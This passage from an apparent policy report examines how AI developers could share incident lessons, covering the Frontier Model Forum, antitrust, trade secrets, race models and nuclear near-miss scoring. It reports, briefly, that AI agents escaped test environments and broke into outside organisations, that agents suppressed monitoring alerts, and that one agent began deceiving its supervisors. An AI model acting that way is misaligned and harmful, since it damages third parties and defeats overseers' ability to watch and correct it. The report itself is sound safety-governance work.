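One could reasonably reply that outsiders need not join if members publish what they learn, and the third row of the table supports this. If the nine outsiders could use a fix as soon as the members did, repeats would fall from 9.8 to 3.2, almost as low as with full membership. Publishing also avoids arguments over whom to admit.

The benefit depends on how quickly the fix reaches outsiders and whether they act on it. If it reaches them a year after the first member's failure instead of four months, the expected number of repeats rises to 5.1. If it reaches them in four months but only half of them apply it, the number is 6.5. Experience in other industries suggests that the less hopeful figures are more realistic. The findings on Three Mile Island were public, but the Soviet Union did not act on them. Open access to NASA's database has not closed aviation's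 safety gap between countries. Even within WANO, which gives its members far more detail than the public gets, most of the important events of 2010 had a precedent.

The Forum may also not publish what outsiders need. Its website covers capabilities, risks and safety practices, but it shares vulnerabilities and threat intelligence through a private channel, as Meserole explained. A description of good practice can help a new developer set up its tests. A warning that a particular test environment lets agents escape would prevent a repeat, but members have good reason to keep it private until they have fixed the problem, since an attacker could use it too. A sensible compromise would be to give outsiders the fix first and the full account later, though somebody would have to stay in contact with them.

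Publishing also passes lessons only from members to outsiders. If nine of fifteen equal developers are outside the Forum, an outsider will be the first to run into a common flaw in nine cases out of fifteen. Unless the outsider or the victim discloses that failure, members learn nothing from it and may have to discover the same flaw themselves. Outsiders that read everything the Forum publishes would be safer, but the industry would still lose the experience of more than half its developers.

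Capabilities may spread to outsiders faster than lessons do. Meserole warned about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability but not its safeguards. A developer could reach a dangerous level of capability this way soon after entering the field, with little experience of its own failures and no access to its rivals' private reports. This would be a harder case than the nuclear startups, which cannot cause a reactor accident until they have built a reactor.

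Licensing rules and insurers lead new nuclear operators to share lessons from incidents, but AI developers face neither. Governments could create a similar incentive by accepting membership in an incident exchange as evidence that a developer meets its reporting duties.

Chinese developers are unlikely to join a forum of six American companies, but WANO's regional centres offer a possible model. A developer could report to a centre in its own country, which would remove company secrets before exchanging cases with centres elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar for nuclear operators in East Asia, starting with a common way of classifying past cases and a library of them that is unlikely to cause political disputes. The same first step would suit AI, because combining reports from different countries is of little use until everyone describes failures in the same terms. The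 WANO reactors that sent no reports suggest that each centre should also expect a minimum number of reports from every developer and follow up when one sends nothing.

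## Decide what competing AI developers can tell one another

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed, on paper, what they may tell one another. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum in July 2023 with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined later. One of the Forum's founding tasks was to build trusted channels for sharing safety information between companies and governments. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections.

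### What the Forum's members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in its training data). Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

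The agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to. Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these purposes, which include improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. A member that learned of a jailbreak from a rival could use that information to strengthen its own defences but not to make its model more capable.

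Before the agreement, the Forum tried this kind of sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum made sure researchers at the other firms heard about them.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

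Outsiders can check very little of this. The Forum has published its categories and permitted uses, but its reports give no number of items shared, no breakdown by member and no example of one firm fixing a problem because of another's warning. NASA publishes how many reports ASRS receives each month and who sends them, and WANO has admitted that about 30 reactors sent it nothing. The Forum could publish similar counts without revealing anyone's secrets. Even the number of members that shared something in the past year would show whether the pool is active.

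### Whether a developer's own accidents qualify

The three categories cover dangers that a developer might face or create, but none is specifically for incidents. Most of the Forum's examples involve an outsider attacking a model. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own agents attacked another company, so the breach was not a threat in the Forum's sense. OpenAI could still have shared parts of it, because the hole in the test environment was arguably a weakness that compromised safety, and the agents' hacking ability was a capability of concern.

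Anthropic's visa application case fits the agreement less well. Nobody attacked the model, and filling in a form on a public website is hardly a dangerous capability. A member could perhaps describe the behaviour as a flaw in the model's "intended functionality", a phrase broad enough to cover most failures. But a member that preferred to keep quiet could reasonably say the agreement did not cover it.

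The Frontier Model Forum considered incidents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. It distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, voluntary exchange from which all sides learn. Incident reporting is a formal, usually one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. In slides for a NIST workshop, the Forum said that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

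Under this scheme, near misses belong mainly with information sharing. The Forum argued that broad reporting duties would bury serious cases under minor ones and discourage firms from sharing early warnings. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its concern about volume is fair, and ASRS shows that a voluntary system can collect many minor cases. But ASRS protects its reporters by law and draws on hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the Forum depends on six companies choosing to share information.

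The Forum also recommended that taking part in a sharing scheme should not accidentally create a duty to report to regulators. No American operator has left INPO over its rule that legally reportable defects must reach the NRC, though utilities have less choice about membership than AI developers do.

### A threat that all of them faced

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from replicating their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Semafor's article does not mention the Forum, but such copying could fall under the Forum's "threats" category, and its director later raised the issue with Congress.

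The three rivals had almost the same interest in the April case, because a cheap copy of any of their models would compete with all three. Each firm could also pass on the signs of a copying attempt without admitting a failure of its own. By contrast, a developer that reports its own accident may help its rivals while exposing itself to embarrassment and lawsuits. The April case is therefore good evidence that competitors can organise quickly against an outsider, but much weaker evidence that they will describe their own mistakes.

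### The Forum beside ASRS and INPO

In January 2025, two months before the Forum's agreement, Simpson and colleagues argued in the Oxford paper on voluntary initiatives that such schemes can use companies' expertise without burdening them excessively. They drew on regulators' documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, and addressed both the Forum and a consortium that the US government's AI Safety Institute had convened. The table compares what the Forum has since built with two of the older schemes.

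| | ASRS | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects reports | NASA, from anyone in aviation | INPO staff, from member plants | Members exchange information through the Forum |
| Protection for the sender | Identity removed; limited immunity from FAA penalties | Confidential, but legally reportable defects go to the NRC | Confidentiality and limits on use; no immunity from regulators or courts |
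| Peer inspection | None | About every two years | None announced |
| Sanctions | None | Pressure from other chief executives, insurance costs, possible suspension | None announced |
| Publication | Public database and monthly bulletin | Evaluations and grades stay private | Categories, permitted uses, general progress reports |

Anyone can read ASRS's cases, and INPO's inspectors check whether plants have applied its lessons. The Forum doesn't publish cases and, as far as it has announced, doesn't inspect its members. If a member ignored a warning, probably nobody outside that company would know.

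### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts judge most cooperation by its likely effects, but they treat a bare agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without further inquiry. Executives who discuss their companies' failures with rival developers may therefore worry about being accused of coordinating their products.

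Amodei said in September that the industry would benefit from a limited exemption so that AI companies could work together more on safety. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver for those talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. He cited airlines as companies that help one another with safety.

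The Justice Department seemed open to the idea. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said it was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. He offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern and added that none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces competition law, was more hostile because he suspected that companies wanted an exemption to protect themselves from competitors.

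Under the existing guidance, from 2014, companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, are unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that sharing incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques is similar. Discussing model capabilities, training investment, release dates or the pace of development is riskier, because these concern what each company will sell and when.

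The first big lawsuit supports this distinction. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They said this made their subscriptions less valuable, but did not object to each company slowing down on its own. The reported complaint rests on public statements about the pace of development, and a warning about a faulty test environment would give plaintiffs a much weaker case.

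Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for broad antitrust protection that would let them slow development together. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts in November whether such an agreement needed special treatment. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, including business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One respondent argued that the Supreme Court might not allow safety benefits to excuse a loss of competition. If so, an incident-sharing scheme should avoid restricting competition in the first place, because it could not be defended on safety grounds.

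Guidance shapes what the federal agencies do and may persuade courts, but it does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could go further by passing an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would protect reports about loss of control, which the Forum's agreement covers least clearly because its categories omit the subject.

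The Justice Department did issue AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerned how companies should control their own systems. It encourages firms to detect and report problems themselves. Smalley's (2026) account, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, does not mention cooperation between competitors.

Restricting who can join a scheme can also create a legal problem, because excluding smaller rivals may put them at a disadvantage. Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Admitting any developer that accepts the same duties would answer this complaint and increase the number of incidents shared.

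Competition law looks like a manageable obstacle to sharing information about failures. Companies can leave out prices, plans and release dates, have a lawyer attend, and each decide separately what to do with a warning. The Justice Department has offered to discuss concerns, and seeking a letter that approves a well-defined incident exchange would take the companies little effort.

### Trade secrets

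A useful incident report may contain information valuable to a rival. If an agent began deceiving its supervisors after the developer changed how it was rewarded in training, explaining the failure also means describing the training method. Trade secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer could keep that protection if it shared the details under a confidentiality contract, but not if it published them.

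The Forum restricts how members use what they receive, but these limits are hard to enforce. An engineer who learns from an incident report how a rival trains its models will still know it when she returns to her own work, and her employer may not know which of her later ideas came from the report. The companies could reduce the problem by sending reports only to safety staff, though at many developers the same people probably work on both safety and capabilities.

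Removing the sender's name protects AI developers less than it protects pilots. ASRS, the aviation reporting system, receives thousands of reports a month, so it is hard to trace one to a particular pilot. In a pool of six companies, each recipient knows that a report came from one of the five others, and details such as the number of agents in a test might be enough to identify the sender. With fifteen companies there would be fourteen possible senders, so a larger industry makes sharing easier in this respect.

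Many lessons reveal little about how a company trains its models. Anthropic's lesson from the visa applications, for instance, would not help a competitor build a better model. Sharing lessons conflicts most with keeping training methods secret when the failures begin in training, and those failures are also the least likely to recur at a company that trains differently.

Trade secrets could still considerably limit what sharing achieves. Suppose that 40% of failures come from test environments and shared software, 30% from staff procedures and 30% from training. If developers kept every report of a training failure private, sharing could help with at most 70% of failures, and fewer in practice, because not every lesson applies at other companies. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published a breakdown of AI incidents by cause that would show the real ones.

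### Details that would help attackers

Some reports would help attackers if they leaked. A description of a working jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it, and the Forum says that some of the tools it is developing are too sensitive to publish. Sharing such material with more companies makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9% with five recipients and 13.1% with fourteen.

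In computer security, a company that finds a flaw usually tells those who can fix it and gives them time to do so before the public learns the details. This works poorly for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can fix the flaw in its next model, but every existing copy stays vulnerable, so the full description might have to remain private for as long as people use those copies.

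Accidents without an attacker are easier to share. An outsider gains little from knowing that a company's test environment once let agents reach the internet, as long as the company has closed the gap. Other developers most need a way to test for the same weakness, and a test can often omit the method of attack. While a company holds a report back, other developers may repeat the failure.

### When knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous

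Even if sharing information were legal and put no secrets at risk, developers might be safer not knowing some things about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen, using a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

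Suppose two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.01 from that level would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, but it would also raise the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases that the team wins anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team wants to change, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

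Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team would give up all its precautions rather than lose, so the stronger one can win only if its safety is no greater than its lead. If the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, its safety is 0.7 and the chance falls to 30%. Knowing the capabilities therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knew either capability.

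The effect of information shrinks as the number of teams grows. With n teams, the winner's safety is 1/n without information and averages 1/(n + 1) with it. For fifteen teams, the chance of disaster is about 93% without information and 94% with it, so nearly all the risk comes from the number of competitors. These percentages come from a deliberately simple model and are not forecasts.

The model leaves out what teams might learn from each other's failures. Suppose a shared report revealed the teams' capabilities but also contained a fix that removed some of the risk. With two teams, the fix would have to remove a quarter of the risk just to bring it from 67% back down to 50%. With fifteen, it would have to remove less than 1%. Both figures assume that teams don't take fewer precautions because of the fix.

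Later work is less pessimistic about the effects of information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing for a dangerous military technology. In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but it can intensify a close race. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. The older model is an extreme case, in which the slightest lead decides the winner.

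Not knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that may agree to hold back, each of which sees the other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay makes it more tempting to break the agreement, because the cheating firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. Knowing a rival's capabilities helps these firms keep their promise because they have an agreement to enforce, whereas in the earlier model it encourages corner-cutting.

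Developers could also share information as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. When the prize for leading is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. An incident exchange could similarly give newcomers access to other developers' lessons in return for accepting safety rules.

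How people react to their position in a race may matter more than the level of danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a report showing that a rival is further ahead than expected could do harm, even if its technical lesson is sound.

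### Share the failure and leave out the capability

Competition law and the race models both suggest that developers should tell one another how something failed and as little as possible about how good their models are. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, conflicts with this rule because a rival could use that information to judge its position in the race. But the Forum's members may need it to prepare defences against a new kind of cyberattack.

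Safety lessons are hard to separate completely from competitively sensitive information. For example, a report that an unreleased model broke into another company's systems reveals that the model can do so. But the table suggests that developers could share much of an ordinary incident report after removing the most sensitive parts.

| Part of the report | Value to another developer's safety | Main objection to sharing it |
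|---|---|---|
| Which control failed, and in what conditions | High | Helps attackers until someone fixes it |
| The fix, and a test for the same weakness | High | May reveal how the company runs its systems |
| How long staff took to notice | High | Embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Training method behind the behaviour | High if others train similarly | Trade secrets |
| Benchmark scores and computing power | Usually low | Intensifies the race; competition law |
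| Planned release date | None | Competition law |

The standard form could leave out the bottom two rows. A neutral analyst could read the training details and pass on only the general pattern, much as NASA's staff remove a pilot's identity but keep the account of what happened. When the capability itself is dangerous, members might share a warning and a defence without naming the model that prompted the warning, although in a pool of six the others might soon work out which model it was.

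### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the new body's board. Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

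OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), whose title uses the body's tentative name, says that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

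The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. A reporting standard would make companies' reports easier to combine, but it would not by itself get lessons from one company to another. The published plans do not specify whether members would report only to the authority or governments, or also to one another. They also do not specify what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

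If the authority were to collect incidents, its auditors could ask each developer what it had done about a rival's failure, a check the Forum lacks. That would make the authority more like INPO than FINRA. But INPO had the NRC's backing at Peach Bottom, and the authority's founders have gone ahead without a regulator.

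## Allow for the accidents that sharing cannot prevent

Even if every AI developer reported every incident and acted on every lesson, accidents would still happen. Some faults may do catastrophic harm the first time they appear, and some lessons will become outdated before anyone can use them. Shared fixes can also fail everywhere at once, and developers may use safer systems more aggressively.

### When the first accident is the catastrophe

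Sharing lessons from an accident helps only if someone is left to learn from them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that trial and error cannot work for disasters that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, because nobody could observe the result, limit the damage and do better next time. People have to foresee such threats and pay for precautions in advance. One of his examples is the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could not safely find out by running the test.

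Strictly, the argument covers only disasters that leave nobody able to respond. The nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But a weaker version of the argument applies to any accident far worse than those before it, because an AI accident that killed thousands of people would be a terrible way to discover a fault.

The risk of accidents that sharing cannot prevent grows with the number of developers. Suppose a fault gives no warning and would cause a catastrophe at any one developer once in 1,000 years on average. Over a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% with five developers and 13.9% with fifteen. Sharing incidents changes neither figure, because the fault causes no earlier incidents to learn from.

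The best reply is that many faults cause near misses before they cause a catastrophe. Suppose all developers have the same fault, and each incident it causes has a one in ten chance of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a near miss. If each developer fixes the fault only after its own first incident, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41% with five developers and 79% with fifteen. If all of them fix it immediately after the first near miss at any developer, only the first incident can be a catastrophe, so the chance is 10% however many developers there are.

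So learning from near misses can stop this risk from growing with the industry, but only if somebody recognises them. If the flaw keeps recurring until developers recognise a near miss, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 10% to 18% when they recognise half of the near misses, and to 53% when they recognise one in ten.

Bostrom accepted part of this reply. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy humanity. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

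### How the NRC scores a near miss

Since 1979 the NRC has estimated how close events at American reactors came to damaging the core. The idea came from a 1978 review of the government's first large study of reactor risk. The reviewers wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to real events as they occurred. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this work the next summer, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

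Operators must report certain events to the NRC, and an initial screening screens out about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest, if necessary with a computer model of the plant. The model contains event trees, branching diagrams that start with something going wrong and show what happens if each safety system works or fails. The analysts mark whatever actually failed as failed, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged.

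Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two backup generators that each fail one time in 50, a separate emergency pump that fails one time in 20, and a crew that fails to restore power in time once in ten attempts. The core is damaged only if all of these fail, which has a chance of two in a million. If one generator was already out for repair, the chance is 100 in a million. The two events look the same from outside, but the second is 50 times as likely to damage the core.

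The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the probability that it would have led to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the significant ones. In one of them, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The operators cooled the reactor with other pumps. The NRC puts the chance that the event would have ended in core damage at 40%.

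The list also includes the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, the forerunner of Three Mile Island. The NRC scores it at one in 1,000, barely high enough to count as significant. In the 18 months between the two events, ten others reached that level, and eight of them scored higher than Davis-Besse. An analyst with these scores in early 1979 would have had good reason to worry about American reactors in general, but no particular reason to look at that valve.

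The total was more informative. According to the NRC, the first precursor report, covering 1969 to 1979, named three major contributors to the risk: the Three Mile Island accident, the Browns Ferry fire and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. The current scores for the last two are 0.4 and 0.3. Adding them to the one actual accident gives 1.7 expected accidents in a little over 400 reactor-years, or about one per 250 reactor-years. That is 40 times the rate that MIT's study later used as its starting point. The two near misses alone would have implied about one per 600. This sum is rough, and an early review for the NRC endorsed the method for ranking events, which takes less precision than estimating the risk.

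Counting near misses would be much less useful without scoring their risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A relief valve's failure to open at the South Texas plant in October 2024 was more typical. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) scored it at three in a million. Operators could have prevented dozens of events like this one and still left most of the risk in place.

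### What a similar score for AI would need

To score AI near misses this way, analysts would have to agree on the outcome to avoid, list the routes to it, estimate how often each remaining safeguard fails, and get a steady supply of reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Automated monitoring would not be enough to supply the reports. The paper cites a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

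Listing the routes is probably harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that the nuclear method assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, its reasons for acting are hard to inspect, and its errors may not be visible in its output.

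Suppose an agent has got out of its test environment. Monitoring misses it 30% of the time, limits on its passwords fail 20% of the time and the defences of an outside target fail 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the near miss gets a score of 0.6%, the chance that all three safeguards fail. But a capable agent might defeat several safeguards in the same way. OpenAI reported in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. If an agent that gets past the monitor also gets past the password limits half the time, the score rises to 1.5%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would change with every new model.

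Several groups have attempted parts of the task. Jackson and colleagues describe a method called PRA for AI, in which assessors examine a system's abilities, knowledge and access and trace how each could lead to harm. The method rates systems rather than incidents, and it gives bands of risk because there is no record of past failures from which to calculate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues also discuss Bayesian networks, sets of linked probabilities that analysts can update as incidents occur. These are closer to what the NRC does, but experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated starting probabilities.

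*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) estimates the chance of an accident when people work alongside humanoid robots. Its estimate climbs steeply once enough different warning signs have appeared, and levels off when the same sign keeps recurring. The study was able to use observed accidents to set the point where the climb begins. There is no such record for catastrophic AI accidents, and nobody seems to have published a score for an actual AI incident.

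Developers could start by ranking incidents, which requires less. A panel could count how many independent safeguards were still working when each incident ended. If it screened out 85% of reports, as the NRC's programme does, the 1,200 a year imagined earlier would fall to a manageable 180. Ranking would at least direct attention to the few incidents that may carry most of the risk.

### Lessons that go out of date

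The learning curve used so far assumes that knowledge gained from experience never fades. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found, using data from several organisations, that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly, so an organisation's total past output greatly overstates what it still knows.

Suppose a lesson loses half its value every year. A developer with ten years of steady work then has the effective experience of about 1.4 years. At a learning exponent of 0.3, its accident rate is 1.8 times what it would be if lessons kept their value. After only three years, the rate is within about 4% of the lowest level it will ever reach. A lesson that takes four months to reach other developers has lost about a fifth of its value by then. AI developers replace their models every few months, so some of their lessons may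 fade faster than this, though nobody has measured how fast.

The problem is probably smaller than it looks. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records of American wartime shipbuilding, the best-known case of organisational forgetting, and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had. Some faults also stay relevant for decades. The NRC counted 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in 1990–1992 and another 16 in 2022–2024. Among the precursors that came from inspection findings, the most common causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting faults. These are organisational problems that a new reactor design, or a new AI model, would not remove.

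Developers can also turn each incident into a test and run it on every new model, so that they don't have to remember the incident. But a new model may fail in a slightly different way and still pass the test.

Fading does not get worse as the number of developers grows. Fifteen developers that share fully replenish the pool three times as fast as five do, so it holds three times as much current knowledge. Total accidents still rise by a factor of 2.16, the same as without fading. Newcomers lose more from fading, because ten years of pooled work by five developers would be worth about seven firm-years to a new entrant instead of the 50 it would be worth without fading.

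### Fixes that fail everywhere at once

In February 1983 the Salem plant in New Jersey needed an automatic emergency shutdown. It had two breakers for this in case one failed, but both did. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Three days after that, both breakers failed again. Each time, a latch had stuck in both breakers, so the second gave no protection against a failure of the first. The NRC scores the event at one in 200.

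Sharing could make the AI industry more like those two breakers. Developers might install the same monitoring software, run the same safety tests and hire the same specialists. Several laboratories have already used the same evaluation contractor. A flaw in any of these would affect everyone who relied on it.

Suppose fifteen developers each have an independent 2% chance of an accident in a year. The chance that five or more have one in the same year is about one in 120,000. A shared tool then cuts each developer's own risk to 0.5%, but once in 600 years the tool fails and causes an accident at all fifteen. Each developer's total risk falls by two-thirds, to about 0.67%, which is enough to offset growth from five developers to fifteen. But the chance of five or more accidents in one year rises about 200-fold, and such a year would bring accidents at all fifteen developers. Several simultaneous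 accidents could also do more harm than the same number spread over decades, because they would overstretch the people who respond to them.

Research on banks has found a similar trade-off. Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?*, modelled a minimum capital requirement for financial institutions. Each institution took less risk, but their failures became more closely linked. This is a theoretical result about finance, so it shows only that such a trade-off is possible.

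However, a common tool usually gets more scrutiny than fifteen in-house ones, and one repair fixes it for everybody. Standardisation also helped French nuclear plants outperform American ones. For most faults, a shared fix that works is worth the small chance that it fails everywhere.

Developers can also limit the damage. They could share the description of a failure and let each firm build its own safeguard, which costs more but makes a common flaw less likely. Alternatively, five of the fifteen firms could install a new tool a month before the others. In the earlier example of a common flaw whose fix takes four months to spread, the extra month for the other ten would add about 0.35 repeats. That seems acceptable if it shows whether the tool has a serious flaw. Staggering matters more in a larger industry, because a tool that everybody uses can cause accidents at fifteen firms instead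 of five.

### Safer systems, pushed harder

If incident sharing makes AI agents more reliable, developers will probably give them longer tasks and more access. Economists use the term risk compensation for taking more risk in response to greater safety. If shared lessons cut accidents per task by two thirds and a developer triples the number of tasks, it has as many accidents as before. This may leave its customers much better off without helping the people its accidents harm.

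Evidence that firms behave this way is mostly indirect. In Gan's race model, faster racing cancelled part of the gain from better safety research. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, studied Calship, one of the largest American wartime shipyards, where output per worker rose impressively. More equipment per worker and lower quality accompanied the rise, with quality measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. Part of what looked like learning was safety traded for speed. But the yard was under wartime pressure and was not reacting to ships having become safer, so this evidence is more about haste than about compensation for added safety.

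American nuclear power provides the best evidence on the other side. Its plants run far more of the time than they did in the early 1980s, yet the NRC counted only 74 accident precursors in 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since its precursor programme began. The NRC also checked whether its "risk-informed" initiatives had added risk and found no sign that they had. These initiatives let operators relax some requirements that calculations show matter little to safety.

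That finding is reassuring but not conclusive. Two events accounted for most of the decade's risk, so the NRC's trend tests could easily have missed a moderate increase. The NRC was also judging the effect of its own policies. And nuclear operators need its permission to run a reactor harder, while an AI developer can give its agents more freedom overnight.

Whether compensation grows with the number of developers depends on competition, and race models give conflicting results on its effect. If more rivals make each developer more eager to turn safety into speed, the gain from sharing will shrink just as the industry needs more of it. Accidents per developer would reveal this, but accidents per task would not, because they could keep falling while the industry total stayed the same.

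## Judge the result: the AI incidents of 2026

Serious accidents are too rare to show soon whether sharing works, so the incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 on are a better guide. Most have dates that show how long the failure took to come to light.

### What to measure

Each incident can be judged by how long the developer took to notice it, then to tell the victim, and then to tell other developers. The sharing delay is the sum of these times and the time the other developers need to install a fix. If victims usually noticed the failures first, the developers' own monitoring is weak, and failures with less watchful victims are probably going unnoticed. For the industry as a whole, the useful figures are the number of repeats after the first disclosure and the share of developers that acted on the warning.

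The number of reports is a poor measure, as it is in aviation. Anthropic's count kept rising in 2026 because the company kept looking harder, and some of the events it found were already many months old. In July it searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found nothing else as serious, according to a later Anthropic assessment. After that it looked for milder cases and published a batch of them in October.

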